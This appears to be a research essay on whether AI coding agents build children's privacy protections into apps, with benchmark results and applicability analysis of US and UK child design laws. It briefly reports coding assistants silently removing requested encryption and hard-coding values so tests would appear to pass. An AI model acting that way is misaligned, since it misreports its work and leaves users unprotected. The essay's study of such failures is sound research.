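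More recent evidence comes from accessibility, another design duty that clients seldom mention. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) used automated checks to test 90 websites built by coding agents against WCAG, the international accessibility guidelines. The sites averaged about 80 faults each but broke fewer than four different WCAG criteria. The agents repeated a few mistakes many times, which suggests that a short list of corrections could remove most of the faults.

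Some failures are hard for a client to see. For Privacy International's *Bad Vibes*, an experienced developer used AI coding assistants to build several products. A health app gave administrators access to aggregated user data by default. For a messaging app, the developer asked for standard encryption, but the assistant eventually removed it without saying so. Messages still arrived, so the app seemed to work. These few case studies can't establish how often such failures happen.

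Some research on privacy in generated code addresses a different problem from whether the software protects its users. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026), for example, examines whether models reproduce personal data they memorised in training.

### How the client's wording changes the result

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents obey a law that the client might not mention. Eleven models had to choose an image for a website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch deck. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half under copyright. The two kinds looked alike, but an agent could tell them apart by opening a file of information about each image.

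The researchers varied the request in four ways and also gave the tasks to 176 people. This table shows how often some of the models, and the people, chose a copyrighted image for the website:

| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
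| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

When nobody mentioned copyright, Llama-4-Scout did no better than random choice, which would produce a violation about 50% of the time. People did only slightly better than the best models on the same request, but they improved much more when told to respect copyright.

In the last column, every proprietary model infringed copyright less often when the client dismissed licences than when the client didn't mention them. The researchers suggest that any mention of copyright may make these models more likely to take it into account. The open-weight models infringed copyright more often when the client dismissed licences.

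At least with some models, a client who says nothing may therefore be as risky as one who openly doesn't care. The comparison with children's products is imperfect, because the copyright agents could settle the question by opening one file. An ordinary project has no file that shows whether a 9-year-old will use the app, so an agent would have to infer it or ask.

Commercial goals can also make deceptive designs more common. When Chen and colleagues told models to maximise sales, time on site and returning visitors, the share of components with them rose from 52.5% to 68.3%. A client who wants children to open the habit tracker every day has a similar goal. Telling the models to follow ordinary usability principles instead, such as clear feedback and consistency, lowered the share to 46.7%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

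### What happens when someone supplies the rules

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-CC, a benchmark that tests whether agents find and follow written rules. The researchers turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check, such as a 71-character limit on the first line of a commit message. Four models, each running in two agent programs, then attempted 500 coding tasks.

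In one version, the researchers gave the agent links to the guidelines and told it to read them before starting. Agents tried to read them in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of the text in 12.6%. The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs with one of the agent programs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6% with either program.

In the other version, the researchers put the rules in a file inside the project. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and their compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points. They still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Compliance improved most for rules on commits, from about 60% to nearly 90%. For rules that required agents to disclose AI assistance, it rose only from about 18% to 29%.

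Other experiments also compared results with and without guidance:

| Experiment | Guidance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Xing | 31 detailed coding guidelines | 46 to 59 risky instances per tool | None |
| Hui and colleagues | A reminder to respect copyright | Violations in 38% to 50% of tasks | 10% to 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Twelve rules based on human values | Deceptive designs in 54.2% of components | 38.9% |
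| Dang and colleagues | Rules in a project file instead of links | 43.1% of applicable rules broken | 34.3% |

In the Android study, Liao and Xing scored the apps on the same ten kinds of fault that their guidelines covered. The fall to zero therefore shows that agents can follow precise instructions, such as requesting a permission only when a feature needs it, but not that they would notice a duty missing from the guidelines.

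The 15.3-point fall in deceptive designs is weaker evidence. It comes from a follow-up with two models and six types of component, and the differences among the five prompts tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). All the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 to 11 deceptive components out of 36, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. In the same follow-up, the usability prompt did slightly worse than no guidance.

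The SWE-CC result could understate how well agents would follow child design duties, because its rules are specific to each project. Django, for example, requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask forbids one, so an agent can't know the rule without reading it. Models have probably learnt something about COPPA in training. But the result could also overstate compliance, because the SWE-CC agents knew there were rules to look for, which an ordinary brief would not tell them. The measurements contain some error too, since reviewers rejected about 13% of the automated checks they sampled.

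Some coding agents may never follow an instruction to consider child users, even if developers include it in every project. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined instructions that developers had written in files for coding agents. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never. Part of this pattern is an artefact of small samples, because the researchers could check the median instruction against only three commits. The pattern is still a reason to test each instruction separately, because agents with an average compliance rate of 80% could always ignore the one about children.

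### Can an agent find the faults afterwards?

An agent could also build the app first, then review it for violations. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested 11 methods for this kind of review on 1,951 labelled GDPR violations from 15 open-source projects. The methods included eight language models and an agent that could look up legal articles.

The best model's first choice of article was correct 61.6% of the time when it was given the relevant lines of code, but the best method's first choice was correct 17.4% of the time when it was given a whole file. When the methods had to name every article that a piece of code violated, the best score was 5.75% on a measure that penalises missed and false answers and weights rare and common articles equally.

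These figures probably make the task look harder than reviewing a children's app would be. More than half of the violations came from a single piece of spyware. Some violations also depend on code elsewhere, since a line that opens the camera may be lawful if another part of the app has already obtained consent. The methods also had to identify the legal article as well as the fault, which isn't necessary when checking whether a stranger can read a child's profile.

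*SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents in software, notes that compliance checks mostly happen after the software is built, and calls for checks throughout development. For child design duties, automated tests of an app's defaults would do this better than asking an agent at the end whether the app complies with the law.

### Why agents leave protections out

Models learn from existing code, and much of the code in children's apps has handled privacy poorly. *COPPA Compliance* (Schneier, 2018) quotes a study of 5,855 popular free Android apps for children, which found that most potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of third-party SDKs. Many of those SDKs had settings to turn off tracking, but most apps didn't use them or used them wrongly.

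Liao and Xing found other signs that coding agents imitate existing apps. Of 9,875 popular Android apps, 76% showed at least one of the data minimisation problems they looked for. Unrestricted backups were common in both the human-written and the generated apps, and both handled biometric data such as fingerprints correctly. Android's defaults could also explain this pattern, because they make the backup fault easy and the biometric fault hard for anyone to introduce.

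Models also use a different mix of deceptive designs than human designers do. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social pressure, such as warnings about low stock, made up 91% of the deceptive designs on those websites but only 14% in the generated components. Visual tricks and hidden information together made up 6% on the websites and 63% in the components. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods.

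A client who can't program would have trouble correcting any of this. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that such people may rely heavily on what the AI produces and inherit its faults.

Tests of coding agents also tend to reward features that work. *GameAnything* (2026), which evaluates nine combinations of model and agent program on building games, checks whether each game runs, responds to actions and plays well. If companies train agents on similar scores, the training would teach them little about privacy. This effect is plausible, but these experiments measured finished agents, not their training.

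Agents can build in protections and still produce working features. In SWE-CC, giving agents the rules changed the share of tasks they solved by less than one percentage point on average. In Copyright-Bench, agents completed more than 98% of tasks, and every task had a lawful solution.

The best-supported explanation is that ordinary requests don't prompt the agent to look for rules. Hui and colleagues examined 100 copyright violations and found that in about 45, the agent never opened the image's copyright information. In about 25, the agent opened it but still chose the image, sometimes because it assumed the client had already secured the rights to everything in the project folder. The agent put the client's instructions ahead of the law in only about 10. Similarly, an agent given cartoon artwork by a client could assume that someone has already dealt with the rules on children.

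### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would give agents matched briefs that differ only in their clues about children. For the habit tracker, every brief would ask for the same profiles, leaderboard, reminders and artwork, and would add one of these:

| Version | Added to the brief | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | "For people who want better habits" | The agent's ordinary defaults |
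| Adults | "For staff at an accounting firm" | Whether the agent adds protections that adults don't need |
| Indirect clue | "We'll promote it through primary schools" | Whether the agent infers that children will use the app |
| Direct clue | "For children aged 8 to 12" | Whether the agent applies the duties once it knows |
| Direct clue and rules | The same, with a list of duties | Whether the agent can carry them out |

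If an agent did well only in the last version, for example, its problem would be a lack of rules, which its developer could supply. A longer list of rules would probably not help an agent that failed even in that version.

The clue must not change the product. A cartoon pet would be a poor choice because the agent would have to build something different. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) applies the same principle in another field. Its paired tasks change only the chart that the agent sees and keep the workflow, available actions and scoring fixed. By contrast, *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes a test of AI website builders that used standard prompts for a shop, a healthcare provider and a school for blind people. These differ in much more than their audience, so a difference between the websites would be hard to attribute to the audience alone.

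Researchers should score the finished app's defaults with automated checks, such as trying to view a new user's profile as a stranger. Appearance would be a misleading measure, because an agent could respond to "children" with bigger, brighter buttons and change nothing else. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (2026), a model produced vibrant colours and compact menus for students, and a clearer, more formal interface for senior academics. The agent also shouldn't be able to see or edit the checks. Privacy International's developer found that an assistant had written fixed values into a program so that the program would appear to pass its tests.

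Researchers should report the level of protection as well as the difference between the adult and child versions, because an agent that makes every profile private would show no difference, just like one that makes every profile public. They should also record whether the agent's plan mentions children, to tell whether an agent that adds no protections failed to recognise children or recognised them and failed to act.

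The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 50% of apps have private profiles when the brief contains no clue, and 65% do when it contains an indirect one. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 170 apps per version:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166

Chen and colleagues had 72 components per prompt in their follow-up, so they could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The 170 apps should come from many different briefs, because repeated builds of the same habit tracker are likely to resemble each other.

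Human developers should get the same briefs, since the copyright experiment showed that people also overlook rules nobody mentions. Researchers could then repeat the test with a client in a hurry and with one who wants children to return every day.

To complement the experiment, researchers could audit the defaults of live agent-built apps that children use. They could find these apps with the method Deng and colleagues used, which identified agent-built software partly from markers that agents leave in a project's history, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. The audit would show which defaults reach the public, including any corrections that clients made, but only the matched briefs could show whether a clue about children changed what the agent built.

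## Which obligations should an agent apply to a given product?

Agents do better when somebody gives them the rules, but a list of every child design duty would be wrong for almost any product. Some duties bind only large companies, some protect only users whom the company knows to be minors, and courts have blocked others. An agent therefore has to find out whether a law applies to an app before checking whether the app complies.

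### Five decisions, in order

1. **Place.** Where will people be able to use the product? The company's own address matters much less, because the UK GDPR, for example, covers a foreign company that offers its app to people in the UK. App stores let developers choose countries but not American states, so a US release reaches all 50.
2. **Size.** Does the client pass each law's size threshold? The agent needs the client's annual revenue, the number of people and devices whose data the app will handle, and the share of revenue that comes from selling or sharing data.
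3. **Age.** Does each remaining law protect under-13s or under-18s, and does it cover all likely users or only those whose age the company knows?
4. **Status.** Which duties will be in force on launch day, which start later, and which has a court blocked?
5. **Good practice.** Which other protections are worth building although no law requires them?

If the client can't answer a question, the agent should keep the law on the list until it finds out.

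The agent should repeat the second step after designing the app, because the design can change the answer. California's general privacy law covers a business of any size if at least half its revenue comes from selling or sharing personal information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Carolina Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a similar test for South Carolina's design code, and its *Paradigm Shift in the Palmetto State* explains that Maryland uses the same model. An app funded by behavioural advertising arguably meets all three tests from its first day, so an agent could bring a tiny company under three state codes by adding one advertising SDK.

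### Why applicability comes first

If an agent checks an app against California's design code without checking whether the code applies, it will probably find faults even when the client is far too small to be covered. The client then pays for unnecessary work or learns to ignore the agent's warnings.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, built a system that settles applicability first. It works as follows:

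1. A language model turns each legal provision into a short program. One condition tests whether the provision applies, and another tests whether the case complies. The program also records effects on other provisions, such as exceptions.
2. A checking step scores the program for faults such as missing exceptions, and the model revises it, for up to ten rounds.
3. For each new case, the system turns the conditions into specific questions about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. The answer to each can be true, false or unknown.
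4. If a provision doesn't apply, the program skips it and everything beneath it. It reports a violation only if the provision applies and the case fails the second condition.

One of the paper's examples shows why the question about time matters. A public agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A model working without the system concluded that the agency had complied because it had published them. But people had a right to see the information at any time, and they couldn't see it for 16 months.

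The researchers tested the system on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and South Korea's privacy law. They reported recall and F1, a score that combines recall with precision (here, the share of warnings that were correct). Precision can be worked out from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

| Law | Method | F1 | Recall | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Asking the model directly | 46.0 | 96% | about 30% |
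| EU AI Act | Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 85% | about 98% |
| GDPR | Asking the model directly | 43.5 | 73% | about 31% |
| GDPR | Code-as-Auditor | 61.2 | 75% | about 52% |
| South Korean law | Asking the model directly | 29.4 | 88% | about 18% |
| South Korean law | Code-as-Auditor | 55.3 | 80% | about 42% |

When asked directly, the model found most violations but also raised many false alarms. On the EU AI Act, about seven in ten of its warnings were wrong.

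A strong coding agent would probably gain less from the system. GPT-5 wrote the programs, but a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions about each case. On two other legal tasks, the system beat GPT-5 alone by a much smaller margin, scoring 92.0% against 90.7% on telemarketing rules and 82.7% against 78.8% on US tax law.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of deciding applicability first. Removing the whole program structure cut F1 by about 31 points on the South Korean law but by less than 2 on the EU AI Act. None of the tests involved children's law. The checking step can confirm that a program is well formed, but it can't guarantee that it matches the statute's meaning, so a lawyer should review each rule before agents rely on it.

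### A source and a date for every rule

In August, Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026) listed Georgia's social media law among those that courts had at least partly blocked. On 15 October, a federal appeals court rejected NetChoice's challenge to the law (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026), and Georgia can now enforce it (Manins, *Georgia can limit minors' social media accounts, judges say*, 2026). An agent that relied on the August list would have been wrong about Georgia within about two months.

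Size thresholds also change, as LexBlog (2026) shows for Nebraska. When the state's design code took effect on 1 January 2026, it covered only companies that had more than $25 million in revenue, dealt in the data of at least 50,000 people, households or devices, and earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Since 17 July, a company that earns most of its revenue online is covered if it meets either the $25 million or the 50,000 threshold. An online game with 60,000 players and little revenue was therefore exempt in June and covered in August.

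Summaries can also contradict each other or miscite the law. The National Law Review's *US State Law Status* (2026) reported in March that a court had blocked key parts of Maryland's code, but Loeb & Loeb in June and the legal tracker Ungovr in July reported no injunction. Gravel & Shea's summary of Vermont's two proposed rules swaps their section numbers. In the act, section 2449f covers data and design practices and section 2449g covers age assurance, so an agent following the summary's citations would look up the wrong provision.

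An agent can use summaries to discover that something has changed, but it should take the rule from the statute and its status from the latest court order. It should then store both with the date it checked them. A record for one Vermont duty might look like this:

```python
vermont_push = Rule(
    source="9 V.S.A. § 2449d(a)(1)(H)",
    starts=date(2027, 1, 1),
    blocked=False,
    last_checked=date(2026, 12, 5),
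    applies_if=[
        offered_in("Vermont"),
        most_revenue_from_online_services,
        collects_personal_data,
        minors_at_least(0.02),
    ],
    requires="no push notifications to known minors by default",
)
```

Each condition can be true, false or unknown, as in Code-as-Auditor. If a condition is unknown, the agent should ask the client. It should recheck the conditions whenever it builds or releases a new version.

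*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also stores legal rules with their sources, for a benchmark that tests whether agents break rules under pressure. It links rules when one implies another, conflicts with it or has to come before it. Such links would save work, because an app that hides every user's location by default also meets Vermont's narrower duty to hide a known minor's location from other users.

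The agent also has to search for laws it has no record of. In mid-2026, a New Jersey design code was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026).

### Three policies for a product sold in many places

Once the agent knows which rules apply, it could give each user only the protections local law requires, or give everyone the strictest version of every rule. It could also build a common set of protections for everyone and add local rules where necessary.

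| Test | Minimum for each place | Strictest rule everywhere | Common base with local additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Many versions to build and test | One version, but adults lose useful features | One version and a few switches |
| Error | A wrong age or location removes protection | Adults get restrictions meant for children | The base works without knowing age or location |
| A court changes the law | The app has to change in that place | The whole app may have to change | Usually only a local addition changes |
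| Lawful speech | Limits stay where legislators passed them | Limits spread to places that never passed them | Little effect, if the base limits no content |
| Teenagers' autonomy | Depends on where they live | Parents may control a 17-year-old's account everywhere | Teenagers can change most settings themselves |

The minimum policy, under which the agent builds only what each law requires, could take more work than it seems. The UK, the five state codes and the rest of the US make seven sets of rules. With four age brackets, each feature could need 28 versions, and six features could need 168. The app would also have to collect location data from every user to decide who gets weaker privacy protections. Even then, it might apply the wrong law. Vermont's code, for example, protects Vermont residents, but an IP address shows roughly where a device is, which may not be where its owner lives.

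Applying the strictest rule everywhere avoids those problems but causes worse ones. The Nebraska Legislature's *LB838* (2026) bans notifications to known minors between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on weekdays during the school year. If the habit tracker applied this to everyone, an office worker in Leeds couldn't get an 11 a.m. reminder to drink water on a school day.

It can also be hard to tell which rule is strictest. South Carolina requires covered services to let parents manage a minor's account and privacy settings, according to ZwillGen's *South Carolina Enacts Immediately Effective, Novel AADC* (2026). In a habit tracker, this could reveal a 17-year-old's therapy appointments or contraception reminders to a parent. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) provides that when laws conflict, the one that gives minors the greatest protection from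 harm prevails. That rule doesn't settle whether parental supervision or privacy protects a teenager more.

Applying one state's strict rule in another state can even break the law. Vermont's proposed age assurance rule would cover websites, but California forbids developers from requesting age signals that no law requires. Using a Vermont website's age check in California could therefore be unlawful.

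The common base is the best policy for most small products, if the agent includes only protections that need no age or location data, don't limit what people can say or read, and barely inconvenience adults. Private profiles meet all three conditions. Parental consent, age signals, public audits and notification bans should be added only in jurisdictions that require them.

The policy will probably reduce the client's revenue by leaving out behavioural advertising, and it still lets a 14-year-old make a private profile public as easily as an adult can. The strictest rule makes more sense for a game aimed at 6-year-olds, because few adults would lose anything.

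### What to do with a blocked duty

The agent should take a blocked duty off its list of legal requirements, then consider whether the protection is still worth having, since a company may choose to provide it voluntarily. For example, the agent should never tell a client that California currently requires an impact assessment, but the same client may need one for the UK.

When a court has blocked a duty, the agent should consider why before deciding whether to adopt it. According to DLA Piper, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's data and dark-pattern provisions because they were vague. An agent can deal with vagueness by choosing a specific rule, such as "don't ask for a surname". The agent should be more cautious about adopting a duty that a court blocked because it affects speech, since the client may have good reasons to publish what the duty would discourage.

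For the habit tracker, other laws cover most of what California's courts have blocked:

| Duty blocked in California | Does another law require it here? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes, in the UK | Write one for the UK |
| No unnecessary data | Yes, in the UK, and under COPPA for known under-13s | Collect only what each feature needs |
| Profiling off by default | Yes, under the UK code | Leave it off |
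| No dark patterns | Partly, under the UK code's standard on nudging | Make both choices equally prominent |
| No data use that harms well-being | Partly, under the UK code's standard on detrimental use | Ask specific questions about each feature |
| Like counts hidden by default, on social media | No | Offer a switch and let the client choose the default |

A duty that a court has blocked in one state can still be law in another. Under Nebraska's code, known minors must be able to switch off design features such as visible like counts. As of early 2026, nobody had challenged that code in court, according to Keller and Heckman's *Kids and Teens Privacy 2025 Look Back and 2026 Predictions* (2026).

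An agent should also account for duties that start after launch. If the habit tracker launches on 15 December 2026, Vermont's code will take effect 17 days later, so the agent should build for that code before launch.

A state may also choose not to enforce a duty for a while. California agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge to the 2022 code (Holland & Knight, 2026). The agent should still treat such a duty as law, because the pause can end at any time.

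### Turning "best interests" into questions

The phrase "best interests of children" failed in California, but it is still the first standard of the UK code. A developer can't know each child's circumstances, but an agent can ask what a particular feature might do to different groups of children. Here are some questions it could ask about the habit tracker's leaderboard:

| Question | Answer for the leaderboard |
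|---|---|
| What do children gain from it? | Fun, and a reason to keep up a habit |
| Which children could it harm, and how? | An ill child falls to the bottom. A child with an eating disorder could compete at skipping meals |
| Will children understand what it reveals? | A 9-year-old may not realise that strangers can see the list |
| Who benefits from the riskiest part? | Mostly the company, because a public ranking attracts new users |
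| Can a safer version keep the benefit? | Yes, a ranking among friends that uses nicknames and leaves out food, weight and sleep |

These answers support building the safer version. Removing the leaderboard would be simpler, but the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also gives children rights to play and to associate with others, so removing a social feature isn't necessarily in their interests.

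Reasonable people could still disagree about how serious a harm is. The questions at least show where they disagree, and the client can copy the answers into its impact assessment.

### Which laws apply to the habit tracker

Suppose two people run the company behind the habit tracker. They will launch it in American and British app stores on 15 December 2026, and expect 12,000 American and 8,000 British users in the first year. They expect $150,000 in revenue, all from subscriptions and from advertising that doesn't track users. These figures are illustrative.

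The agent has already estimated a 50% chance that many children will use the app. The app is more likely than that to meet the UK and Vermont thresholds, which are much lower.

| Law | Size test | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | None | Yes, for users the company knows are under 13 |
| UK Children's Code and UK GDPR | None | Yes, because more than a trivial number of children will probably use it |
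| Vermont's design code | None, but most revenue must come from online services | Probably, for known minors, from 1 January 2027 |
| California's design code | Revenue above about $26.6 million, the data of 100,000 people or households bought, sold or shared, or half of revenue from selling or sharing data | No |
| Maryland's and South Carolina's design codes | Revenue of about $25 million, the data of about 50,000 people, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data | No |
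| Nebraska's design code | Most revenue from online services, plus either $25 million in revenue or data on 50,000 people, households or devices | No |
| California's Digital Age Assurance Act | None | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's app store law | None | Yes |
| Connecticut's privacy law | None | Probably, for known minors |
| New York's Child Data Protection Act | None | Yes, for users it knows are 13 to 17 |

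The company's revenue is less than 1% of California's threshold, but being small doesn't exempt it from COPPA or the UK code. The app probably isn't directed to children, so its COPPA duties will probably begin when it first receives a signal that a user is under 13.

It is less certain that Vermont's code applies. The state has about 0.2% of the US population, so the tracker might have only about two dozen users there. A court could decide that this isn't enough to count as doing business in Vermont. The agent should assume the code applies, because the common base already covers most of what the code requires.

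Loeb & Loeb summarise the last two laws in the table. Connecticut requires reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors. New York requires informed consent to use the data of 13- to 17-year-olds unless the use is strictly necessary for the service, so a tracker that collects only the data it needs to work should rarely have to ask for consent.

Several obligations concern the whole app:

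- **Before launch:** The company must write an impact assessment for the UK and explain its data use in language that children can understand.
- **Children under 13:** COPPA requires a parent's consent unless the tracker collects no data from the child, and the UK GDPR requires a parent's authorisation wherever the company relies on consent.
- **Age signals:** The app must handle the signals that Texas's law already provides and request California's from January.
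- **Transparency in Vermont:** For each feature that uses known minors' data, the company must publish what it collects, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it.
- **Retention:** COPPA requires a written policy with a deletion deadline for data from children under 13.

The agent should also tell the client to check the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. It covers services where users can see other users' content, even if the company is small.

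### The habit tracker, feature by feature

| Feature | Main rules | Default | Note for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | UK standards on detrimental use and nudging | Encourages the user, and never begs or falls ill | "The pet may attract children. If you want it to talk, chatbot laws may apply." |
| Streaks | UK standard on detrimental use, and Vermont's duty to prevent foreseeable compulsive use | Pause on missed days | "Vermont has proposed a rule on compulsive design. Check the final text." |
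| Friends | UK GDPR rule against public defaults, and Vermont's high-privacy defaults | By invitation, with fixed messages and a hidden friends list | "If friends become the app's main purpose, social media laws may apply." |
| Leaderboard | The same rules, and the UK's best-interests standard | Off until the user joins, then friends and nicknames only | "Update the impact assessment before making this public." |
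| Advertising | COPPA for known under-13s, and the UK standard on profiling | Based on the screen's content, with no advertising SDK | "Behavioural advertising could bring you under three more state codes." |
| Reminders | UK standard on nudging, and Vermont's notification rules | Off, with quiet hours overnight | "Nebraska restricts these more tightly, and may cover you as you grow." |

Some of these defaults go further than the law requires, because the tracker gives everyone most of the protections that Vermont reserves for known minors.

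Vermont's code also bars companies from asking a known minor to weaken a privacy setting, unless the change is strictly necessary for something the minor has clearly requested. During sign-up, the tracker therefore shouldn't show a 15-year-old a pop-up offering reminders, but it can ask for permission after the user taps "Remind me". The code prohibits a single button that loosens every privacy setting at once.

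Vermont's act doesn't define "push notification", so the company shouldn't count on avoiding the act's notification rules by using local notifications, which the phone schedules itself instead of receiving from a server. The safer choice is for the agent to treat local and push notifications alike and send known minors neither between midnight and 6 a.m., when Vermont bans push notifications to them entirely.

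The friends list probably doesn't make the tracker a social media platform in Vermont, whose definition covers services "primarily intended to connect" users. That could change if the client adds public posts and a feed. By July 2026, 21 states had passed social media laws for minors, according to Mayer Brown, and some require parental consent to open an account.

### What changes when one fact changes

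**The client promotes the app through primary schools.** Under COPPA, the tracker would now probably count as directed to children. If children are its primary audience, every user counts as a child, regardless of the age signal. California's design code still doesn't apply because the company is too small. The pet, private profiles and fixed messages stay the same, but each child now needs a parent's approval before opening an account.

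If the client drops the UK launch, the company no longer has to complete the UK impact assessment or comply with the UK code. This mainly affects teenagers whose ages the company doesn't know, since the American laws that still apply mostly protect known minors. The app's software barely changes, because the common base gives everyone the same defaults. If the client replaced the UK with Germany, the EU's GDPR would apply, and the company would need a parent's authorisation for under-16s wherever it relied on consent to process their data.

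When the app grows to 60,000 users, the company passes Nebraska's threshold, even if its revenue is still small. The ban on notifications during school hours then applies to known minors. Streaks should also be off by default for these users, because Nebraska lists them among the features that encourage use and its code requires the most protective default. The maximum penalty is $50,000 per violation.

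Maryland's and South Carolina's codes may apply too. South Carolina requires an annual independent audit, which the attorney general publishes, and can hold officers personally liable for wilful violations, according to ZwillGen.

It isn't clear whose data counts towards the 50,000. Kilpatrick Townsend's *South Carolina’s New Age-Appropriate Code Design Act Signed into Law* points out that South Carolina doesn't define "consumers", so the total may include people in other states. Nebraska doesn't define the word either. Both states also count devices, so 25,000 people who each use a phone and a tablet would reach the threshold. The agent could add a counter that warns the company at 40,000 devices, since two people running a habit tracker are unlikely to monitor this themselves.

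## What should an agent do when the client does not want the protections, and who is responsible?

Some clients will refuse these protections. An age question reduces sign-ups, private profiles can make a new app look empty, and behavioural advertising often earns more than contextual advertising. The client is usually legally responsible for this choice, but the agent still has to decide what to build.

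### Who bears the duty

Child design duties generally fall on whoever runs the product and decides how to use its data. COPPA calls that company the operator, and the UK GDPR calls it the controller. The *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (South Carolina General Assembly, 2026), which contains the state's design code, covers a company only if it "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data, alone or with related companies. The two-person company fills that role for the habit tracker. It can't avoid a penalty by saying the agent chose the settings, just as Tilting Point couldn't avoid one by saying it had misconfigured its SDKs by accident.

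An app-building platform that also hosts the app is usually a processor under the UK GDPR, meaning a company that handles personal data on the controller's instructions. A processor must keep the data secure and tell the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. The ICO can fine processors directly, and first did so in March 2025, when it fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million for security failures.

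A platform takes on more responsibility if it uses the data for its own purposes. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company train AI models on customer data, including data customers host on the platform. Customers can opt out for free, and Lovable's privacy policy prevails where it conflicts with the terms. A client whose app stores children's names should opt out, because training a platform's models on those names would be hard to justify under COPPA or the UK code.

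If a model only wrote the code, the model's developer never receives the users' data, so these definitions don't cover that developer. But if a model generates what the tracker's pet says, the model's developer receives what children type and will often be a processor.

An SDK supplier that reviews apps itself can gain the actual knowledge that makes it liable under COPPA. In December 2021, the advertising exchange OpenX agreed to pay $2 million to settle such a case. The FTC alleged that OpenX had reviewed apps with phrases such as "for toddlers" in their names and still passed on their users' data for targeted advertising.

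South Carolina goes further than other states by making officers and employees "personally liable for wilful and wanton violations". The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a "novel and extreme enforcement shift". The company owes three times the financial damage it causes and has no grace period to fix a violation. That combination is unique among the state design codes, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code Is Now in Force* (2026). People who lose money because of a dark pattern can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026).

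According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act* (2026), NetChoice asked a court on 9 March 2026 to block the Act, and the request was still pending in July.

People who run apps can also face claims personally elsewhere. In July 2024, the company behind the anonymous messaging app NGL and two of its co-founders settled claims by the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney, including alleged COPPA violations, for $5 million.

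### What AI companies require of their customers

Model developers' rules on children mostly concern products in which children interact with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires products serving minors to follow separate guidelines and all applicable laws. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also permits such products under certain conditions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers from using its models in such products.

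| Company | Can under-18s use a product that contains its models? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Extra safeguards, such as age verification, filtering and monitoring; a public statement of compliance with children's privacy law; telling users that they are talking to AI |
| OpenAI | Yes | Age-appropriate content; age assurance where the law requires it or the product needs it; no personal data from under-13s unless the customer has first set up zero data retention |
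| Google | No, if the product is directed towards under-18s or they are likely to access it | None, because the terms rule out such products |

Google's wording closely matches the UK code's test. If children are likely to use the habit tracker, the app can't use the Gemini API for its pet's conversations, however careful the design. The client could probably still use Gemini to write the app, because the finished code doesn't have to include the model or connect to it.

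Anthropic says it will audit organisations that serve minors, and OpenAI reserves the right to. Both can suspend customers who repeatedly fail to comply.

Anthropic's detailed guidelines for minors don't cover a spelling game that Claude Code writes if the game has no AI features. Anthropic's general policy still applies to the client. It prohibits breaking the law. It also prohibits developing products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and this second rule could cover the worst dark patterns.

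Lovable makes customers responsible for the apps they build and solely responsible for reviewing AI output. Its section on customers' responsibilities mentions consent and a lawful basis for using data, but not children. Most of Lovable's users are non-technical, which means many of them have accepted responsibility for a review they can't carry out.

All these contracts divide responsibility between the company and its customer. They don't bind a regulator, and they give little guidance to an agent whose client refuses a protection. Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* comes closest, because it lets Lovable refuse, suspend or suggest an alternative to an instruction it reasonably believes would break the law.

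Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review advice to individuals about their own legal obligations before they receive it, but exempts general explanations of what a law says. An agent built on Claude should therefore warn a solo developer by explaining the rule, describing what the code does and suggesting a lawyer, instead of saying "you are breaking COPPA".

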